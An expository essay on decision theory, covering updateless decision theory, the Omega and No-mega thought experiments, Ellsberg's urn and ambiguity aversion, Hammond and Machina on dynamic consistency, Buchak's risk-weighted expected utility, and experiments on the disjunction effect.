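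Meacham considers several candidates for the prior. The agent's actual first beliefs, perhaps from infancy, seem arbitrary. He prefers the probabilities she ought to have if she had no evidence at all, and also mentions the initial beliefs of an ideal person in her situation. One complaint is that she should do what is reasonable by her current beliefs. Meacham replies that this begs the question if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility in the standard way. His reply answers that complaint but leaves open which probabilities the agent should use, since people can disagree about what someone with no evidence should believe.

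A reader of Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega. Suppose the agent has a prior probability p of meeting No-mega and 1 − p of meeting Omega. Paying Omega is then worth $4,950(1 − p) as a policy, and refusing is worth $10,000p, so the agent should pay only if p is below about 0.33.

Some readers replied that No-mega doesn't matter once Omega has appeared. Someone who chooses by policy can't use this reply, because she must also count the worlds where No-mega appears instead. A better reply is that one can just as easily imagine a being who rewards people for paying Omega, and without a reason to think either being more likely, their effects on the calculation cancel out. Omega remains in the calculation because his offer is part of the problem. This reply still relies on a judgement about which predictors are likely, which has to come from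 the prior.

### Facts of logic and Soto's critique

Suppose Omega uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. Before calculating the digit, the agent thinks odd and even are equally likely, and paying looks like a good policy. If she still gives weight to the even case after calculating that the digit is odd, she is planning for a mathematically impossible world.

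A reader of Soto's essay suggests that an agent should update on the results of her own calculations but not on what she observes. She would pay when Omega uses a coin but not when he uses a digit she has calculated, and she would never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, objects that no sharp boundary separates the two kinds of information. The reader answers that one can still define such an agent by giving her a fixed prior over universes and letting her revise only what she works out internally. *Embedded Agency* describes a related limit, which is that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation.

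Soto's main criticism concerns agents with different goals, and he has in mind the hope that superintelligent AI systems would cooperate by being updateless. An agent who lets her action depend on what others do can respond well to them, but they can take advantage of this. Suppose two firms must agree on a technical standard. If one insists on its own and the other gives way, the first gets 8 and the second gets 2. If both insist, they get nothing. A firm that waits to see what the other does will give way to one that insists, so a rival who expects this will insist and leave it with 2. A firm that commits to insisting gets 8 if the other gives way, so it should commit if it thinks the probability of this is above 1/4. If both firms think so, both commit and get nothing, although each chose the best policy by its own prior.

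Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent can still learn whatever she likes, and that she then responds as her earlier self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but says that the earlier self must still decide which responses to allow, and that no rule can settle this independently of her beliefs. He also accepts that updatelessness is right for someone who has a prior and wants only to maximise expected value under it. His criticism therefore matters little for a team that shares a prior and a utility function and can choose all its policies together, and more for someone choosing how to bargain with strangers, whose priors may differ from hers.

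### Whether the dependence is real

The repaired rule keeps a ruled-out world only if its utility depends on the agent's policy, and a correlation between the two may not be enough. Suppose Omega never studies the agent's reasoning but knows that people over forty usually pay, and so gives $10,000 on heads to everyone over forty. Even if Omega's predictions are quite accurate, a woman of fifty would get the money on heads whatever her policy was, so D(o*) is empty and she should refuse to pay on tails.

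*When to take one box, when to take two* uses a series of examples to press this point against people who take one box. The first is a version of Fisher's smoking example in which a brain lesion replaces the gene, and almost everyone agrees that smoking is right. In the second, the lesion affects the rule people use to make decisions. The last is Newcomb's problem. The paper defends the causal answer throughout, so opponents need to say where they would start to disagree. It argues that even functional decision theory should recommend smoking in the second case, because what other people with the same decision function do makes no difference to the smoker. Defenders of choosing by policy can accept this and still pay Omega, provided his prediction follows from their reasoning and not merely from a cause of that reasoning.

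It is hard to say what would have happened if a decision function had produced a different output. The function is a mathematical object, so if it outputs "refuse", supposing that it outputs "pay" may be contradictory. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls such suppositions the most problematic part of functional decision theory and tries to do without them. In its framework, an agent is uncertain about both its own policy and its surroundings. The agent's action gives it evidence about other agents that work similarly, so it can predict their behaviour by conditioning on that action. This avoids the contradiction but brings back evidential decision theory's problem of deciding which correlations should count.

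The dependence is easiest to understand if Omega predicts by simulating the agent, as the predictor did in the two-box problem in the previous section. On heads, Omega tells the simulation that the coin landed tails and asks for $100, so an agent who hears the request can no longer rule out heads. If the agent again assigns even odds to being the simulation and cares about the real person's money, paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 even to a causal decision theorist.

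Cooper and colleagues show how far this description extends. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right only 75% of the time, the agent can suppose that he simulates her half the time and otherwise decides at random whether to fill the box. If she counts each occasion on which she chooses, as a thirder does, she assigns a probability of 1/3 to being in the simulation. Taking one box is then better by about $332,667, which is the $499,000 advantage calculated in advance, divided by 1.5, the average number of times she chooses. The method can approximate any prediction rule that varies continuously with her probability of taking one box. It doesn't cover every abrupt rule, such as one that rewards only people who are certain to take one box, not those who would do so 99 times in 100.

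## Preferences that cannot be summed world by world

Omega made the result in one world depend on what the agent would do in another. Ruled-out worlds can also matter without such a link, if how much the agent values a result depends on what she would have got in other worlds. She could cancel the terms for ruled-out worlds only because a policy's value was a sum with one term per world. If she values policies in another way, there may be no such terms to cancel.

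This doesn't always cause trouble. Suppose the film searcher judges a plan by its worst possible result and ignores probabilities. The library plan can't do worse than 0, while the shop plan can end at −2, so she prefers the library both in the morning and after "not listed". A policy's worst result is the lowest of the worst results in its rows, so choosing the best worst result for each row still gives a best policy. Ties are the only complication. If world N gave her −5 whatever she did, the two plans would tie in the morning, but she would still prefer the library in the evening.

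### Betting on an urn

Trouble starts when the agent takes the worst case over probabilities instead of over results. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Someone will draw one at random. A woman already has a ticket that pays 1 if the ball is yellow, and she may add either a ticket that pays 1 on red or one that pays 1 on black. She has no opinion about the mixture, so she judges her tickets by the lowest probability of winning that any mixture allows:

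| Tickets she would hold | Lowest probability before the draw | Lowest probability after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow and red | 1/3, if there are 60 black balls | 1/3, if there are 60 black balls |
| Yellow and black | 2/3, whatever the mixture | 0, if there are no black balls |

Beforehand she plans to add black. If she can wait until someone has looked at the ball and told her that it isn't yellow, she adds red instead. She can predict this reversal before the draw. (If she may toss a coin between the tickets, she can guarantee 1/2 after the news, so she still abandons the plan.)

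For any particular number b of black balls, the value of each pair of tickets is a sum over the worlds in which it wins:

yellow and red: 30/90 + (60 − b)/90

yellow and black: b/90 + (60 − b)/90

The yellow term is the same in both lines. If she had a prior over b, she could cancel that term and compare 30 with her average for b, and learning that the ball isn't yellow would never reverse her choice. But she values each line at the b that makes it smallest. For yellow and red, this is b = 60. For yellow and black, b makes no difference, because each missing black ball is replaced by a yellow one. Once she learns that the ball isn't yellow, the yellow ticket no longer protects her against a shortage of black balls.

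Without the yellow ticket, she would choose red both before and after the news. Ellsberg thought a reasonable person could prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, yet prefer a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. Together these preferences violate the sure-thing principle, and no single assignment of probabilities fits both, because the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires it to be less likely.

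### Hammond's argument and Machina's reply

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond argued that people whose choices are consistent over time must maximize expected utility. He required them to behave at each point of a decision tree as they would if the tree began there, and to base their choices only on the consequences available, not on the shape of the tree.

These requirements rule out the preferences in Ellsberg's example. After the news "not yellow", the yellow ticket can't pay, so a woman who holds one faces the same remaining problem as a woman who doesn't. By the first requirement, they choose the same colour. By the second, it doesn't matter whether they choose before or after the news, so they must also choose the same colour beforehand. The yellow ticket therefore can't affect the choice between red and black. Hammond showed that his requirements, applied to all finite trees, imply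 the sure-thing principle and, if preferences are also continuous, expected utility. He later restated his approach in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022).

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects the requirement to choose at each point in a decision tree as if the tree began there. If a person's preferences can't be summed world by world, a risk she has already borne can still be relevant to what she should do now.

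Machina's best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin argues that his mother should toss again, since she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat. She refuses because he has already had his chance.

No sum over heads and tails can represent her preferences. The values of "Abigail on heads, Benjamin on tails" and "Benjamin on heads, Abigail on tails" add up to the same four terms as the values of "always Abigail" and "always Benjamin". The two coin plans therefore can't both be better than the two fixed ones, as her preferences require.

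One can restore the sum by counting "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" as a different result from "Abigail gets the treat". This seems reasonable for the mother, who cares about how she treats her children. But distinguishing results this way could excuse almost any choice, including that of the woman who drove only when she hadn't heard the traffic report. It is also harder to say what the woman with the yellow ticket has already borne that should make her prefer black, since she wants to win and the ticket can no longer help her.

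### What a reversal costs

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd. Their paper, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, is a draft of the critique they published in 2009 as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*.

If the woman doesn't foresee her reversal, she can lose money for certain. Someone offers her a red ticket for free or, for a small fee, the right to choose between red and black after she learns whether the ball is yellow. She pays the fee because she plans to add black. When she hears "not yellow", she takes red instead, so she has paid for tickets she could have had for free.

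If she does foresee it, she avoids information. If she chooses before hearing the news, she can add black and guarantee an expected payoff of 6.67. If she hears the news first, she will take red, and that plan guarantees only 3.33. She would therefore pay up to 3.33 not to hear a true statement about the ball. People sometimes have good reason to limit their own future choices, as when a smoker throws away his cigarettes. But Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that the smoker can't reason away a craving, whereas she can change how she thinks about an urn.

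Suppose instead that she has the willpower to carry out any plan. The yellow ticket now costs money, and she can have either a red or a black ticket free. At a price of 3, she buys the yellow ticket and plans to add black, which guarantees 6.67 − 3 = 3.67, compared with 3.33 for red alone. If the price rises above 3.33, she doesn't buy it and plans to take red. After learning "not yellow", she therefore bets on black if she bought the yellow ticket, which is now worthless, and on red if she didn't. Her choice depends on money she can't recover, which economics teachers try hard to train students to ignore.

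Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that these results come from trade-offs that arise naturally when probabilities are ambiguous. In the urn example, the woman can't keep Ellsberg's preferences, ignore the yellow ticket once it can't pay, and also carry out her plans. Hammond would have her give up Ellsberg's preferences, while Machina would have her keep taking the yellow ticket into account.

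Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain why the preferences seem reasonable. Outside the laboratory, a person who offers a bet can often influence the odds, so it makes sense to avoid bets with unknown odds. People may carry this habit over to an urn whose contents nobody can change.

### Updating only some of the probabilities

*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) lets the agent keep both Ellsberg's preferences and her original plan. After the news, she drops enough of her initial probability distributions to keep the planned choice best, and conditions the rest on what she has learned.

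In the urn, the woman with the yellow ticket could keep only the mixtures with at least 30 black balls. Once she learns that the ball is not yellow, black guarantees at least a 1/2 chance of winning and red only 1/3, so she adds black as planned. Without the yellow ticket, she could keep only the mixtures with at most 30 black balls, and she would choose red even though she has learned the same thing about the ball.

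A mixture of exactly 30 black balls would be acceptable in both cases, but Hanany and Klibanoff show that this compromise can fail if there is a third option. Suppose she could instead choose a ticket that pays 0.6 on either red or black. Her plans don't change, but to prefer red to the new ticket after the news, she has to rule out every mixture with more than 20 black balls, and to prefer black, she has to rule out every mixture with fewer than 45. So her beliefs about the urn must depend on whether she holds the yellow ticket. Their *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends the approach to other models of how people respond to unknown probabilities.

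Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs about an urn should change only in response to facts about the urn. They also note that the agent can't tell which mixtures to drop until she knows the best plan, so the rule doesn't help her find it. An agent with a single prior doesn't need a complete plan, because she can wait for an observation and then work out only how to respond to it.

### Who chooses the unknown probabilities, and when

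Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, explain such reversals by imagining that a hostile bookie chooses the unknown probabilities. If the bookie must fix the mixture before the draw, the woman should plan to add black, and that is still right after she hears "not yellow". If he may choose the mixture after hearing the news, she should toss a coin to choose between red and black, and should plan to do so from the start. In this second game the bookie can also use the news, so it can leave her worse off. They conclude that there is no real inconsistency as long as the agent knows which game she is playing.

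This suggests that the woman should keep to her plan, because the urn's contents were fixed before the draw. A bookie who could refill the urn after the news would pose a different danger.

In another of their examples, the agent changes her decision whatever she observes. Suppose a forecaster knows that it rains on two days in three, and has a barometer that reads "high" or "low", but does not know how its readings relate to the weather. Before looking, her best rule is to predict rain whatever it reads, which is wrong a third of the time. After either reading, the probability of rain could be anything from 0 to 1, so the safest prediction is a coin toss, which is wrong half the time.

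The Monty Hall contestant has a similar problem if she doesn't know how the host chooses between two goats and switching costs a little. Before he opens a door, her safest plan is to always switch. After he opens one, the worst case is that switching wins only half the time, and she switches only about half the time. Always switching is the better plan because a habit of the host's that makes switching less attractive after he opens one door makes it more attractive after he opens the other.

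Grünwald and Halpern prove that acting on the worst case after the observation is also the best plan beforehand if the set of probabilities is *rectangular*, meaning that it includes every combination of a possible probability for the observation with the possible conditional probabilities after it. The urn's set isn't rectangular. The probability of "not yellow" is (30 + b)/90, and the probability of red after it is 30/(30 + b), so both depend on b and their product is always 1/3. Each can be as low as 1/3. To make the set rectangular, the woman would have to allow both minimums at once, and so consider a probability of 1/9 for red, although she knows that 30 of the 90 balls are red. She would then prefer red before the draw as well, with a guarantee of 1/3 against 0, so the reversal would disappear.

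### Giving more weight to bad results

An agent may have exact probabilities and still not value a plan by a sum. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends *risk-weighted expected utility*, which lets a person care about how results are spread as well as about their average. If the possible utilities, from worst to best, are u₁ to u_n, a gamble is worth

u₁ + Σ_{k=2}^{n} r(P(at least u_k)) · (u_k − u_{k−1})

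The agent starts from the worst result and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious and values a gamble at the expected utility of the worse of two independent tries.

Suppose the film searcher uses r(p) = p² and can also stay at home with another film, worth 4. The figures below compare going to the library with staying at home if Netflix doesn't list the film she wants:

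| If not listed | Morning, streaming worth 10 | Morning, streaming worth 4 | Evening, after "not listed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the library | 6.4 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Watch the other film | 5.5 | 4 | 4 |

With ordinary expected utility, the searcher would choose the library in all three columns. Here the value of streaming in world N affects what she plans to do in the other worlds. When streaming is worth 10, the library plan gives her an 80% chance of 10, so she accepts the risk of finding nothing. In Buchak's theory, the agent updates her probabilities by conditioning, as usual, and r stays the same. After "not listed", the searcher has only a 60% chance of finding the film at the library, so she stays at home.

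She may also turn down free information, and Buchak accepts that this can be rational for such an agent. If a friend offered to check Netflix and, if necessary, go to the library without reporting back, the searcher would value the offer at 6.4. If she checked herself, she would end up following the plan worth 5.5.

The reversal can disappear if she considers many evenings together, because the average result is then almost certain. Taken as a single gamble, a hundred such evenings are worth about 7.8 each with the library plan and 6.8 with the other film. For a hundred evenings on which the film isn't listed, the figures are about 5.7 and 4. She then prefers the library both before and after the news. Someone who applies Buchak's theory to long stretches of her life may therefore act much like someone who maximises expected utility.

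### Choosing before and after learning which case holds

The psychologists Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty*, tested whether people follow the sure-thing principle. Subjects imagined that they had just played a gamble with equal chances of winning $200 and losing $100, and decided whether to play it again. Some versions told them that they had won or lost the first gamble, and another said that they didn't know the result yet. In one experiment 98 people answered all three versions, and in another a separate group of 71 answered each:

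| What they knew about the first gamble | Same people | Separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| Won | 69% played again | 69% played again |
| Lost | 59% played again | 57% played again |
| Not known | 36% played again | 38% played again |

These totals alone don't prove that anyone violated the principle. If 69% would play again after a win and 59% after a loss, as few as 28% might play after both. The others would decline after at least one result, so the principle wouldn't require them to play without knowing the result. Individual answers are better evidence, and the most common pattern among the 98 was to play after a win and after a loss but not when the result was unknown.

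In a second problem, students imagined that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday. More than half would buy it if they had passed, and more than half would if they had failed. If they didn't know the result, most preferred to pay a small fee to keep the offer open until they found out. For anyone who would buy the holiday either way, the fee pays for information that can't change the decision.

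Tversky and Shafir suggest that people look for a reason to choose an option. A student who has passed an exam can choose it to celebrate, and one who has failed can choose it to recover, but one who doesn't yet know the result has neither reason.

Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Replication*, repeated both problems with 890 people online. They measured the effect with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they are perfectly related. It was 0.30 for the holiday, compared with 0.22 in the original, but only 0.11 for the gamble, compared with 0.26. They couldn't rule out zero effect for the gamble. The better-known percentages come from the gamble, so they are less reliable than those for the holiday.

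Neither result shows that people want to value plans in a way that can't be summed. Tversky and Shafir found that people followed the sure-thing principle once they knew what they would choose in each case. Al-Najjar and Weinstein adopt a test of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler, under which a choice is rational if the person wouldn't regret it after seeing an analysis of the problem that added no new information. The disjunction effect looks like a mistake by that test. The refusal of the mother in Machina's example to toss the coin again would probably pass, since she can hear Benjamin's argument in full and still refuse.
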